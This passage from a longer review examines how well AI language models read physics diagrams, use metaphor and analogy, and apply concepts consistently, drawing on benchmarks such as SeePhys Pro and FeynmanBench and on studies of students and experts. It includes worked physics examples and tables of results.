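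A better test keeps the physics fixed and changes only the form. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SEEPHYS PRO*, did this with 1,000 problems from textbooks, school and university exams, physics olympiads and doctoral entrance exams. Ten people with engineering training rewrote and redrew each problem in four versions with the same answer:

- **Level 1:** Words describe everything.
- **Level 2:** A drawing shows the arrangement, such as how the parts of a circuit connect, and the text gives the quantities.
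- **Level 3:** The quantities move into the drawing as labels.
- **Level 4:** A single image contains the labelled drawing and the problem statement in handwriting.

Xiang and colleagues tested 15 models and compared them with 100 Chinese high-school students. The last column of the table shows the share of problems solved in all four versions.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | All four |
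|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.4% | 64.1% | 55.8% | 53.0% | 32.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.0% | 72.0% | 66.5% | 66.5% | 47.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.0% | 67.0% | 56.5% | 46.5% | 33.5% |
| Average of 15 models | 49.2% | 46.1% | 38.7% | 35.8% | 21.4% |
| High-school students | 54.0% | 58.5% | 59.5% | 56.0% | 49.0% |

All three of these models beat the students when the problem was in words. But the students did slightly better with a drawing than without one, while the models mostly did worse. No model matched the students in the number of problems solved in all four versions, although Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only four fewer on the 200 problems that both attempted.

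The share of problems solved in all four versions can't be higher than the score on the worst version. The students scored 54.0% on their worst version and solved 49.0% of the problems in all four, so if they could solve a problem in one form, they could usually solve it in any form. GPT-5.4 scored about the same on its worst version, 53.0%, but solved only 32.6% of the problems in all four.

This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. If the same student met a problem in several versions, remembering it would have made the answers more consistent, whereas a model starts afresh each time. A model's answers also vary by chance, so a model that solves a problem 80% of the time, whatever its form, will solve four out of four versions only 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

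The published percentages allow a rough check on how much chance matters. GPT-5.4 solved 539 of its 800 problems in words. When each problem was presented as a single image, it failed about 190 of those 539 but solved about 75 that it had failed in words. A drawing may have made some of those 75 easier, and GPT-5.4 probably solved many of them by luck. The net loss of about 115 problems is therefore a fairer estimate than 190 of how much the change of form hurt its performance.

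The same calculation gives different results for the other two models in the table. With images, Claude Opus 4.7 went from right to wrong on about 63 of the 200 problems and from wrong to right on 8, a large and clear effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from right to wrong on about 32 and from wrong to right on 23, and a net loss of nine could easily be chance. Images may therefore have hardly hurt Gemini's average, but about 55 of its 200 answers changed between right and wrong, which is a lot for someone with a firm grasp of the material.

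The models in this test date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better. GPT-5, from the summer of 2025, solved 8.9% of the problems in all four versions, so GPT-5.4's 32.6% was a big improvement in less than a year. The gap between words and images narrowed more slowly, from 18.5 percentage points for GPT-5 to 14.4 for GPT-5.4. Most of GPT-5.4's improvement came from solving more problems in every form.

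### Attaching the right number to the right part

On average, the models lost 3.0 points when the arrangement moved into the drawing, 7.4 when the labels moved there too, and 2.9 when everything was combined into one handwritten image. They could usually identify how the parts fitted together, but had more trouble matching quantities to parts.

One of the problems that Xiang and colleagues discuss shows how this happens. A particle of mass *m* and charge *q* flies straight into a magnetic field *B* that fills a strip of width *d*. The field bends its path into part of a circle with radius *r* = *mv*/(*qB*). If the particle has turned through an angle *φ* when it leaves the strip, then *d* = *r* sin *φ*, so its speed is

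$$v = \frac{qBd}{m\sin\varphi}$$

The drawing labels the angle through which the particle turns as 60°, which makes the speed about 1.15 *qBd*/*m*. The model took 60° as the angle between the particle's path and the edge of the field. That would mean the particle turned through only 30°, so the model got 2 *qBd*/*m*. It read the number correctly and used the right physics, but attached the number to the wrong angle.

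It is hard to say whether the model misread the figure or failed to connect it to the equation. The problem required both locating the label and working out which part the angle plays in the equation. A person could make the same mistake by glancing at the figure too quickly.

Other errors are more clearly visual, including most of the Gemini models' errors on the relativity inventory. Donaldson and colleagues found similar errors in a problem about a block on a slope pushed by a horizontal force. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes took the force to be parallel to the slope, as it is in many textbook problems. This mistake can make the answer wrong even when all the later algebra is correct. On a 30° slope, a horizontal push of 100 newtons drives the block up the slope with only 87 newtons and presses it into the surface with 50 newtons, which increases the friction.

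GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro read that drawing correctly. Gemini 3 Pro also got full marks, three times each, on all ten mechanics and electromagnetism problems in that study, which can't be solved without their diagrams. The lower scores on SeePhys Pro are consistent with this. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 29% of those problems even when they were stated in words, so most of its failures had little to do with images. A strong model from late 2025 could read ordinary course diagrams very well, but models still made mistakes when the drawing or the problem was less standard.

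### Right answers without reading the picture

A question can include a diagram without testing whether anyone can read it. In an earlier round of tests by Donaldson and colleagues, six questions had figures, but the text alone was enough to solve five of them. The sixth was about a circuit whose layout appeared only in the figure, and the 2024 models scored between 12% and 15% on it.

In *Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding*, Li, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested models on more than 13,000 questions about handwriting, emojis, graphs, circuits and molecules. The models often failed to recognise what kind of curve a graph showed, yet did better on harder questions about graphs, apparently by relying on general knowledge of how such functions behave. In physics, a model could state Ohm's law correctly and still get the shape of the plotted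 relation wrong.

Xiang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on physics problems that could not be solved without their images, and rewarded it for correct final answers. In one run, they replaced every training image with a black rectangle. The model's accuracy on handwritten, all-image problems still rose from 6.4% to 13.0%. When they trained it with the real images, accuracy rose only to 10.8%. The model could not have learned anything about diagrams from black rectangles, so it must have improved in other ways, such as by picking up typical wordings and practising the physics. A rising score on picture questions therefore does not by itself show that a model has become better at reading pictures.

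Researchers can also test models with the picture removed. In *OmniPhys*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave models a set of hard Chinese physics problems with the image, with a written description in its place, or with the problem text alone. Gemini 3 Pro got both the answer and the reasoning fully right on 25.8% of the short-answer problems with the image, 16.1% with the description and 15.9% with the text alone. It clearly used the images, and they helped it more than the descriptions did.

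GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern, with 2.8% for the image and 5.8% for the text alone. Chen and colleagues suggest that an image can distract some models. Another possible explanation is that they picked these problems largely because five leading models, apparently including GPT-5.2, had failed them. A model tends to do a little better when it retries problems it has just failed, whatever is changed.

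### Feynman diagrams and the whole picture

Particle physicists use Feynman diagrams, in which lines stand for particles and the points where lines meet, called vertices, stand for interactions. Physicists follow fixed rules to translate a complete diagram into an expression that helps predict the probability of the process it represents. A single wrong connection makes the diagram represent a different process.

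*FeynmanBench* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on computer-drawn diagrams from a set of about 2,000. Each model had to list the vertices and internal lines, say which vertices the lines connect, work out the momentum along each line and write the full expression. GPT-5.5, which had the highest overall score, got the vertices right in 84.2% of cases and the internal lines in 77.6%, but the connections in only 45.6% and the full expression in 15.8%. Gemini 3 Flash scored 94.7% on vertices but 16.8% on connections.

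Some of these errors are visual, as when a model takes two lines that merely cross for an interaction. Others have less to do with vision. In any connected diagram, the number of closed loops *L* depends on the number of internal lines *I* and vertices *V*:

$$L = I - V + 1$$

When an electron and a positron annihilate into a photon, which then turns into two muons, the diagram has two vertices and one internal line. The number of loops is the number of internal lines minus the number of vertices plus one, so *L* = 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. If the photon briefly splits into a pair of particles on the way, there are four vertices, four internal lines and one loop. Models often reported counts of vertices, internal lines and loops that break this rule. One can catch such a mistake from the counts alone, so difficulty reading the diagram doesn't explain why the models left it in.

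GPT-5.1 scored 95% on the five Feynman diagram questions in Donaldson and colleagues' problem set, while on FeynmanBench it got the vertices right in only 46.7% of cases and the connections in 3.1%. These results seem to conflict, but the tasks differ. Donaldson and colleagues asked the models to name missing particles and decide which interactions are possible, and looking at one vertex is often enough for this. For example, a down quark (charge −⅓) that turns into an up quark (charge +⅔) must emit something with charge −1, whatever the rest of the diagram looks like.

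The settings may matter too. Wang and colleagues set the randomness of the output to zero. OpenAI allowed that setting for GPT-5.2 only with reasoning off. If the same was true of GPT-5.1, it was tested without reasoning, and FeynmanBench understates its ability. Its score of 46.7% for listing vertices looks suspiciously low.

The scores on FeynmanBench also lack a human comparison. The full expression counts as correct only if every sign and numerical factor is right, and physicists also make mistakes with these. GPT-5.5 attempted only 272 diagrams, apparently none with more than one loop, so its lead over models tested on the whole set is partly due to easier diagrams. The drop in scores from parts to connections is more convincing than the ranking, because it appears in every model on the same diagrams. Wang and colleagues add that almost all of the few fully correct expressions were for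 textbook diagrams, which suggests that the models remembered them.

### Drawing a diagram

Kohl's experts and novices usually began by drawing, but nearly all tests of models involve reading pictures drawn by someone else. Chen and colleagues included 761 tasks in which a model has to produce or edit a physics diagram. In one, a ray of light from a point passes through a lens, and the model must add another ray to find where the image of the point forms. It can draw the ray that goes straight through the centre of the lens and mark where the two rays cross.

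Chen and colleagues gave such tasks to five image-generating systems, and three physics graduate students graded the results for physical correctness. Average scores ranged from 0.10 for Qwen-Image-Edit-Plus to 0.29 for Gemini 3 Pro Image, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the lens task, two systems got the focus of the lens wrong, and two others added lines that didn't belong. The drawings looked neat, so the systems had more trouble with the physics than with the drawing.

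These scores are weaker evidence about the language models that solve physics problems. An image generator may misplace a line even if a related language model could describe in words where it belongs. A language model can also write a short program that draws the rays from calculated coordinates, but Chen and colleagues didn't test that. They also didn't test whether sketching a problem helps a model solve it, which is how Kohl's experts used their drawings.

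Chen and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 grade the same drawings. Its average scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.75 and were at least two and a half times the graduate students' for every system. It scored GPT-Image-1 highest, rather than Gemini 3 Pro Image. Experts who sketch a problem then check whether the sketch makes sense. If GPT-5.1 misses a stray ray in a drawing it is grading, it would probably miss one in its own.

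## Metaphor and analogy in physical reasoning

Physicists also picture things without drawing them. When a physicist says that a hot stone loses energy to the cold water around it, they are describing energy as something the stone had and the water now has. Physicists use such metaphors so constantly that they rarely notice them. West listed metaphor among the expert abilities he hadn't tested.

### Energy as something to have and to lose

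In 1980 the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that everyday speech is full of metaphors that people take for literal statements. People talk of having a cold, catching one and giving it to a colleague, as if an illness were an object. Lakoff and Johnson called such a pattern a conceptual metaphor, a systematic way of thinking of something abstract as something concrete. It is systematic because if being ill is having an object, then falling ill is getting it and infecting someone is giving it to them.

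Physicists talk about energy in much the same way. Amin (2020), in *Coordinating metaphors in science, learning and instruction*, analyzes the phrase "energy exchange". An object's energy is a number that physicists calculate from its state. When two objects interact, one number falls and the other rises by the same amount, but nothing literally passes between them. Describing the change as an exchange is still a quick way to convey that the loss and gain are equal and connected.

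Physicists need more than one metaphor to express everything they have to say about energy. Amin found that Richard Feynman, in his published physics lectures, described energy as a possession that objects gain or lose when it moves between them. When energy changes form, he described the forms as containers that energy moves into and out of. Conservation required a quantity, so he described energy as an amount of stuff or a height on a scale. Experts switch between these metaphors without saying so, and students have to follow the changes.

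### Analogy as a match between relations

The psychologist Dedre Gentner gave a more formal account of analogy in 1983. *Examining Student and AI Generated Personalized Analogies in Introductory Physics* (Sirnoorkar, Allen and colleagues, 2025) uses it to explain the old comparison of an atom with the solar system. The solar system is the familiar side, called the base, and the atom is the target. The sun corresponds to the nucleus and the planets to the electrons. The two systems must share a relation, in which a central body attracts the lighter ones around it, but they don't have to share features such as the sun's yellow color.

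Under Gentner's rules, an analogy requires more than a general resemblance. Each object can correspond to at most one object in the other system, so the sun can't stand for the nucleus in one sentence and an electron in the next. If "attracts" in one system corresponds to "attracts" in the other, whatever does the attracting must correspond too. People also prefer a connected set of relations, such as a cause with its effect, to a few unrelated similarities.

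After matching the base to the target, a reasoner can carry over other relations from the base as guesses about the target. This makes analogies useful but risky. Planets attract each other, so a student may guess that electrons do too, but electrons repel each other.

An analogy in this sense is usually a comparison that someone makes on purpose and could write out as a list of pairs, whereas a conceptual metaphor is a habit that recurs across thousands of sentences and that most of its users couldn't name. Lakoff and Johnson also trace many abstract ideas to bodily experience, such as handling objects and putting them into containers. Gentner's rules involve only objects and relations, so they apply just as well to a comparison between two sets of equations.

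### Two pairs of students and a beaker of water

Jeppsson, Haglund and Amin (2015), in *Varying Use of Conceptual Metaphors across Levels of Expertise in Thermodynamics*, recorded two pairs of Swedish students as they solved three problems about entropy aloud. One pair were near the end of doctorates in physical chemistry, and the other were halfway through an undergraduate chemistry degree. By the second law of thermodynamics, the total entropy of a system and its surroundings can't decrease, so entropy determines which way a process can go by itself.

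In the first problem, a beaker of water at 0 °C goes into a freezer at −10 °C, and the students have to explain what drives the freezing. Freezing lowers the water's entropy, which seems to break the second law until one includes the freezer. When a small amount of heat *dQ* enters something at absolute temperature *T*, its entropy changes by

$$dS = \frac{dQ}{T}$$

Suppose that 1,000 joules leave the water, enough to freeze about three grams of it. The water is at 273 kelvin and the freezer at 263, and both temperatures stay practically constant. The total change is

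$$\Delta S = -\frac{1000}{273} + \frac{1000}{263} \approx -3.66 + 3.80 = +0.14 \text{ J/K}$$

The total goes up, so the water can freeze. In a room at 283 kelvin (10 °C), the same sum comes to about −0.13, so the water stays liquid.

One of the doctoral students worked this out in words, without the numbers. The student described moving heat from the beaker to the "room", meaning the freezer, where the entropy would rise by more than "what I lose in the beaker". The student explained that a given amount of heat raises entropy more at a lower temperature.

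The metaphor could help here by treating heat as a possession that someone carries from one place to another, so that what leaves the beaker is what arrives in the freezer. The same 1,000 joules therefore go into the formula twice, once with a minus sign and once with a plus, which leaves only the two temperatures in the denominators to compare. Jeppsson and colleagues suggest that the metaphor generally helps in this way, by connecting a law, an equation and a physical situation that would otherwise have little to do with each other.

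The student also described entropy as something that is lost and gained, but this metaphor has a limit. If entropy were only transferred, the freezer would gain exactly what the water lost, and the total would stay the same. Instead, the freezer gains 0.14 more than the water loses, and this extra entropy isn't transferred from anywhere. The student evidently knew this, because the explanation depends on the gain being bigger than the loss.

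The undergraduates also began with the second law and said that entropy increases, "as always". But they didn't recall the formula and couldn't connect the law with the heat leaving the water. They ended up wondering why water freezes at a particular temperature at all.

They did better on a problem about a gas that slowly pushes out a piston without exchanging any heat. The answer is that its entropy doesn't change. One of them remembered this from a recent exercise, and together they worked out why: the larger volume raises the entropy and the lower temperature reduces it. If one mole of helium doubles its volume in this way, it cools from 300 to 189 kelvin, and the two effects cancel:

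$$\Delta S = R\ln 2 + \tfrac{3}{2}R\ln\frac{189}{300} \approx 5.76 - 5.76 = 0$$

where *R* is the gas constant, 8.31 joules per mole and kelvin. The doctoral pair took another route. They drew a graph of pressure against volume and talked of how "one walks along the same line" and can get back to the starting point, as if the student, the gas and the point on the graph were one and the same. Someone in each pair found the answer strange.

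### Counting the pronouns

Jeppsson and colleagues counted how often the students used "I", "you", "we" or "one" to place themselves metaphorically in relation to the system:

| Role of the speaker | Doctoral pair (523 turns) | Undergraduates (238 turns) |
|---|---|---|
| Owns or observes the system | 30 | 1 |
| Handles the system | 17 | 9 |
| Is the system | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 51 | 10 |

That is roughly one turn in ten for the doctoral pair and one in 24 for the undergraduates. Almost all of the difference comes from the first row. Relative to how much they talked, the undergraduates imagined handling the system slightly more often than the doctoral students did.

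The study included only four people, too few to establish how experts in general differ from beginners, and Jeppsson and colleagues present their conclusions as hypotheses. They also concede that the metaphors might be superficial features of language that contribute nothing to the reasoning, though they think this unlikely because the metaphors fit together so consistently. But they count "one gets" as a metaphor in which a formula is a machine that delivers a result, even though the phrase is also an ordinary way to talk about calculations.

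Understanding the problem could also have led to the metaphors. The doctoral students knew the formula and could see what to do with it, so they had more occasion to talk about moving heat around. The undergraduates solved the piston problem with few metaphors once one of them remembered the principle. Even Albert Einstein treated entropy as a purely mathematical quantity in his 1905 paper on light, which Jeppsson and colleagues examined for comparison, though he wrote of electrons that absorb energy.

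*Conceptual understanding of quantum physics across varying levels of expertise* (Gierus, 2025) found a similar contrast in interviews. A physicist who runs a quantum laboratory used 18 different metaphors for an electron, including waves and probability, and connected many of them. A novice physics teacher used only a few, mostly particle-like ones. Having several metaphors helps because each one shows part of what an electron does and hides the rest. This matters more than the numbers, since only two novice teachers took part and a specialist naturally has more to say about electrons.

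### Taking the metaphor literally

Until the nineteenth century, many scientists thought that heat was a substance, an invisible fluid called caloric. Physicists still use the vocabulary of that theory, though they have abandoned the theory itself. *The Importance of Language in Students' Reasoning About Heat in Thermodynamic Processes* (Brookes and Etkina, 2015) examines how such language relates to students' reasoning about heat.

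In one study, researchers interviewed ten university physics students and found that some reasoned about heat as if it were a property of an object's current state, like its temperature. In modern physics, heat is energy moving from a hotter object to a colder one, so an object can have energy but doesn't contain a certain amount of heat.

Some helium in a cylinder shows what goes wrong. It starts with a volume of 10 litres and a pressure of 100 kilopascals, and ends with twice the volume and twice the pressure. Its energy is one and a half times pressure times volume, so it rises from 1,500 to 6,000 joules, whatever happens in between. The heat *Q* has to supply this increase and also the work *W* that the gas does when it pushes the piston out:

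$$Q = \Delta U + W$$

If the gas is heated first at a fixed volume and then expands at the higher pressure, it does 2,000 joules of work and absorbs 6,500 joules of heat. If it expands first, at the lower pressure, it does 1,000 joules of work and absorbs 5,500 joules of heat. A student who thinks of heat as stuff inside the gas will expect the same amount of heat in both cases, because the gas ends up in the same state.

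In the freezer problem the same picture did no harm, because water does practically no work as it freezes. So physicists aren't making a mistake when they say that heat flows, provided they know when to stop relying on the picture. Brookes and Etkina connect the students' errors to the language around them, but their interviews can't show that the language caused the errors, because a student with the wrong idea would also choose words that fit it.

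### What models produced when 839 students asked

The language model's training text is full of these metaphors, so it would be surprising if a model didn't use them. Sirnoorkar and colleagues collected a large sample of comparisons from students and from AI in spring 2024, at Purdue University in Indiana. The students, mostly future engineers, had to explain a graph called the Morse potential, which gives the energy of two atoms at a distance *r* from each other:

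$$U(r) = E_M\left[\left(1-e^{-a(r-r_{eq})}\right)^2-1\right]$$

The energy is lowest, at −*E*ₘ, when the atoms are at their equilibrium distance *r*ₑq. It rises steeply if they get closer and levels off if they move apart. The constant *a* sets how narrow the dip is.

The students first explained the graph as they would to a second grader, a child of seven or eight. Nobody told them to use a comparison. Then they explained it in terms of a hobby or other interest of their own. Later in the same exercise they asked an AI tool to explain it to a second grader. Sirnoorkar and colleagues analysed the 839 complete sets of answers:

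| Explanation | Contained an analogy |
|---|---|
| Student, for a second grader | 323 (38%) |
| AI, for a second grader | 806 (96%) |
| Student, in terms of an own interest | 805 (96%) |

The students could produce analogies as often as AI did when the task called for one, drawing on chess, baking, beekeeping and many other subjects. But most did not think of using an analogy for a child, and many of those who did picked the spring already drawn on their graph. The models were of GPT-4's generation or older, so the result is weak evidence about the quality of current models' analogies. It is also weak evidence about the quality of analogies in general, because the count includes wrong ones.

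One of the printed AI explanations has two atoms holding hands and compares their attraction to a stretched rubber band. The further one stretches a rubber band, the harder it pulls. If two atoms are a distance *x* beyond equilibrium, the pull between them is

$$F = 2aE_M\left(1-e^{-ax}\right)e^{-ax}$$

which is strongest at *x* = (ln 2)/*a* and then fades to nothing. One student compared the atoms with friends who miss each other after a while but drift apart if they don't meet for years. This analogy includes the fading, which the rubber band leaves out. A comparison of two examples doesn't show that students were better on the whole, but it does show how little the presence of an analogy settles.

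### Knowing where an analogy fails

Teachers and researchers have looked more closely at the mistakes. *Unlocking Scientific Concepts* (Shao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote three analogies for each of ten concepts from Chinese high-school textbooks, and only 16 of the 30 were correct. Some contained objects that behave in impossible ways, and others gave one object two different roles, which breaks Gentner's one-to-one rule.

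Shao and colleagues then added instructions against these errors, including one not to force similarities that don't exist. GPT-4o again got 16 out of 30 right. When it picked the best of its three attempts for each concept, all five biology analogies were good, but three of the five in physics were wrong.

A physics teacher explained what was wrong with a model's analogy for nuclear fission and fusion. The model had tried to find a counterpart for everything, but the teacher thought a good analogy should cover only one feature. Falling dominoes, for example, are easy to compare with a chain reaction, since each splitting nucleus sets off others. But the fragments of a split nucleus also weigh slightly less than the original, with the missing mass appearing as energy, and dominoes don't get lighter when they fall.

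Producing an analogy is a different skill, and GPT-4o was clearly worse at it. Shao and colleagues tested its analogies with 44 students. Those who had the analogies next to the textbook text were more confident about their answers in both physics and biology, but significantly more accurate only in biology. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models probably make fewer such errors. The study also didn't ask GPT-4o to criticise analogies, and a model that writes a flawed one might find the flaw if asked, as a person might.

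### New metaphors, and what happens inside

A model can explain the metaphor "heat flows" because thousands of texts explain it. Metaphors that are new to the model are a better test, though it's hard to be sure what is new when the training text is on the scale of the internet. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' interpretations across several datasets, tasks and prompts. According to its subtitle, surface features matter more than deep understanding.

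In *The Geometry of Metaphor*, Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026) asked eight openly available models whether a paraphrase fitted a short sentence, such as "The politician is glass", adapted from a metaphor that a person had made up. The models were right in 70 to 86% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. They were small and medium-sized models, a few generations behind the best, so this is a low estimate of what models can do.

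Li and her colleagues also examined how a model represents metaphor internally. A model turns each word into a long list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. The researchers ran a model on a sentence with a metaphor, such as "The wit is dry", saved some of these numbers and put them into a run on "The skin is dry". If the model then labelled the second sentence as metaphorical, the transplanted numbers must have carried that information. Much of it was in the numbers for the full stop. One general pattern for metaphor also worked better than separate patterns for temperature, taste and so on.

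Changing the numbers could also change what a model wrote, though less reliably. After such a change, a model that had explained "icy" in "icy pavement" as cold and slippery explained it as cold and unfriendly. So these models represent something like "this word is meant figuratively", and it affects their output. But calling a pavement unfriendly makes no sense, so marking a word as figurative is separate from working out what it could sensibly mean. The experiments also used only simple English sentences, none of them about physics.

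### Do models match relations?

Analogy in Gentner's sense requires grasping relations separately from the things they relate. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026) tests part of this ability in 11 open models. Each prompt gives two relations among three people or things, and the model has to infer another. For instance, if Ana is Ben's mother and Ben is Carl's father, then Ana is Carl's grandmother. The larger models did this reliably in most of the settings, whether or not the names were new to them. This is encouraging, but new names don't change the subject matter, and an analogy has to carry relations from one subject to another, such as from planets to electrons.

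*The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) examines how models carry out that step internally. The models it studied represented the relation between two things and used it when they solved an analogy. When they failed, the cause was often difficulty applying the relation to the new case, about as much as difficulty recognising it.

*Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy and Metaphors* (2026) is more sceptical, arguing that language models don't match relations in Gentner's way at all. Nothing in their design forces them to match each element with only one other. On a set of more than 400 scientific analogies, GPT-4 and similar models often chose structurally wrong matches when the wrong options were similar in meaning. On simple puzzles of the form "A is to B as C is to what?", models did about as well as children aged 7 to 12, but largely by picking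 a word associated with C.

The test results are a fair criticism of the 2023 models. The argument from their design is weaker, because nothing obvious in a human brain forces one-to-one matches either, and people can still make them. Only testing can show whether a system keeps its matches consistent, and the newer models need new tests.

### Putting an analogy to work

The best evidence that current models can reason with an analogy comes from biomedical research. In *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash 50 research problems. The model first had to write out an analogy with a problem in another field, listing the matching objects and shared relations, then use it to look for a solution. In one case, the model compared an implant that releases a cancer drug into tissue to a leaking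 underground tank, and proposed using software that engineers use to predict how pollution spreads through groundwater.

Depending on the model, 50 to 69% of the solutions found this way were judged novel, compared with 2 to 9% when the models were free to name any solution. When the models had to search other fields but didn't write out an analogy, 22 to 38% were judged novel. Listing the matching parts therefore seems to have increased novelty beyond the effect of searching other fields. Another model judged the novelty, but human judges agreed with it reasonably well.

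Novel solutions are useful only if they work. Human judges considered 67% of the solutions reasonable approaches to the problem, and Shen, Druckmann and Zou built solutions for four problems. Their solution for predicting properties of short strands of genetic material achieved the best result so far on two datasets.

Another analogy shows why someone still has to check that the two cases match. It compares brain signals with seismic waves, and leads to a method that locates earthquakes by comparing the waves' travel times. Seismic waves take seconds or minutes to arrive, but the brain's electrical signals reach sensors on the scalp almost instantly, so there are no useful travel times to compare. The general idea of cancelling errors between neighbouring sources may still apply, but the method would need reworking.

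Models also tend to return to the same few comparisons. Shen, de Sousa and colleagues (2026), in *On the Diversity of Analogy Making in Large Language Models*, asked ten models to write ten creative and diverse analogies for each of many sentences. On average, the ten analogies came from only about two areas. The Purdue students' hobbies look far more varied, but they came from hundreds of people, few of whom would find ten unrelated analogies for one sentence either.

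### Is a body necessary?

People who think that understanding depends on bodily experience argue that the idea of a possession comes from years of grasping things, dropping them and having them taken away. A physicist who speaks of losing energy draws on that experience, and the small intuitions about effort and motion that diSessa describes have similar origins. Gierus presents the strong version of the theory, in which people can understand abstract ideas only through more concrete ones. A language model has never held or lost anything, so on this view it has the words of the metaphor but not the experience behind them.

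There is some evidence that this affects what models notice. Hicke and Kristensen-McLachlan (2024), in *Science Is Exploration*, gave three OpenAI models example sentences from Lakoff and Johnson's book and asked which words had a more basic meaning than the one in the sentence. In a sample of 100 sentences, each model found all the metaphors in more than 60, and GPT-4o did best. But the models had trouble with small words such as "in". All three missed it in a sentence about something being in the centre of someone's field of vision, which treats the field of vision as a container. Containers are a standard example of an idea people get from using their bodies.

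This evidence is weaker than it looks because most people would also overlook "in", which was Lakoff and Johnson's point about such metaphors. The successes are also a little suspect, since their book is famous and the models' training data may have included discussions of its examples.

The same theory can also support the other side. If conceptual metaphors are as systematic as Lakoff and Johnson claim, then ordinary text contains the whole pattern: what one can do with a possession, what follows from giving it away, and which of these things people also say about energy. A model could learn this pattern without touching anything. The reasoning about the freezer needs only the part that says what leaves one place arrives in the other.

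The evidence from the doctoral students doesn't show which of the two views is right. Jeppsson and colleagues inferred bodily images from the students' words, but a model without a body can write the same words. The words alone therefore give little reason to think that the students' reasoning depended on such images. Jeppsson and colleagues point out that they would need other evidence, such as gestures. People probably do use bodily experience to understand energy and heat, but it doesn't follow that every system has to. The broader question of whether text alone can give words meaning doesn't depend on physics.

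### A bucket and a capacitor

A pair of questions could separate the three abilities. In the first, a teacher compares a capacitor, a device that stores electric charge, to a leaking bucket. The capacitor loses charge through a resistor, and half is left after ten seconds. How much is left after twenty?

The comparison is a common one, and it fails in an interesting place. Water leaves a hole in the bottom of a straight-sided bucket at a speed that depends on the square root of the depth. If the bucket would be empty after a time *T*, the depth at time *t* is

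$$h = h_0\left(1-\frac{t}{T}\right)^2$$

A draining bucket that is half full after ten seconds has 17% of its water left after twenty and is empty after 34. If a capacitor loses half its charge every ten seconds, it has 25% left after twenty, and in theory the charge never reaches zero.

In the second question, the researcher invents a substance that leaves a box exactly as water leaves such a bucket. Again, half is left after ten seconds. This time there is no textbook formula for the substance, and the right answer is 17%.

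| Approach | Capacitor | Invented substance |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the bucket only where it applies | 25% | 17% |
| Takes the bucket literally each time | 17% | 17% |
| Assumes halving each time | 25% | 25% |

A model that produces an appealing bucket analogy could be in any of these rows. To find out whether it knows the limits of the analogy, a researcher would ask it which features of the bucket carry over to the capacitor before it calculates anything. The researcher would also have to ask about a real bucket, in case the model doesn't know how buckets drain. The test would need many such pairs of questions, because a single pair soon ends up in the training data.

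The invented substance could also test the argument about bodies. Suppose the hole is halfway up the side of the box. Anyone who has used a leaky bucket expects the flow to stop when the box is half full, even though nobody has said so. If models draw such conclusions about many different objects as readily as people do, they have learned from text what people learn by handling things, or at least as much of it as this kind of reasoning needs. If they do well with formulas but often miss the obvious consequence of a hole in the side, that would be better evidence for the embodied view than we have now.

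## Using a concept consistently beyond the test question

To answer the questions about the bucket and the capacitor, a model has to apply a familiar idea to an unfamiliar case. Teachers rarely require this of students. If a student can state Newton's third law and answers a few questions about it correctly, most teachers assume that she can apply it to any pair of objects that push or pull on each other.

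*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why a few questions can usually show whether a person understands a concept. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and each leads to regular mistakes. For example, a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables. Someone who thinks the pattern is five, eight and five will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a couple of poems are enough to reveal the mistake.

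They also put this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a rule *f* that labels every relevant example *x* as valid or invalid, and one such rule, *c*, is correct. A set of questions *S* is a keystone if, for every rule that people actually hold,

$$f(x)=c(x)\ \text{for every } x \text{ in } S \quad\Rightarrow\quad f=c$$

and no smaller set would do. The truck and car questions from the FCI can illustrate this. Suppose that people hold only three ideas about the forces between two vehicles:

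| Idea | Truck hits car | Car pushes truck at steady speed | Car pushes truck and speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forces are always equal | right | right | right |
| One vehicle always pushes harder | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| The forces are equal only at steady speed | wrong | right | wrong |

Either the first or the last question would then be a keystone by itself, because only someone with the correct idea gets it right. But a model might have learned the right answer about vehicles and still give the wrong one about a magnet and a nail. The table omits this pattern because no student is expected to show it. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages that were only façades, for cases where a model answers the keystone questions correctly but gets the concept wrong elsewhere.

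Even for students, the condition holds only roughly. Yasuda and colleagues found false positives among students with perfect FCI scores.

### Defining a rhyme scheme and writing one

To look for such cases, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, but none from physics. Each model first had to define each concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts. They classified examples, for instance by deciding whether two words form a slant rhyme. They generated examples under constraints, such as a game in which a particular player has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. They also edited examples, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing part.

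GPT-4o correctly explained what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, but when it had to complete one, it produced words that didn't rhyme. When asked about the result, it answered that the words didn't rhyme.

The table gives error rates for concepts that the model had defined correctly:

| Model | Classifying | Generating | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% |
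| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33.0% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven models | 27.5% | 40% | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues report 55% for classifying because they doubled the error rate in that column, so that guessing between yes and no would give 100%. The table here shows the rate before doubling.

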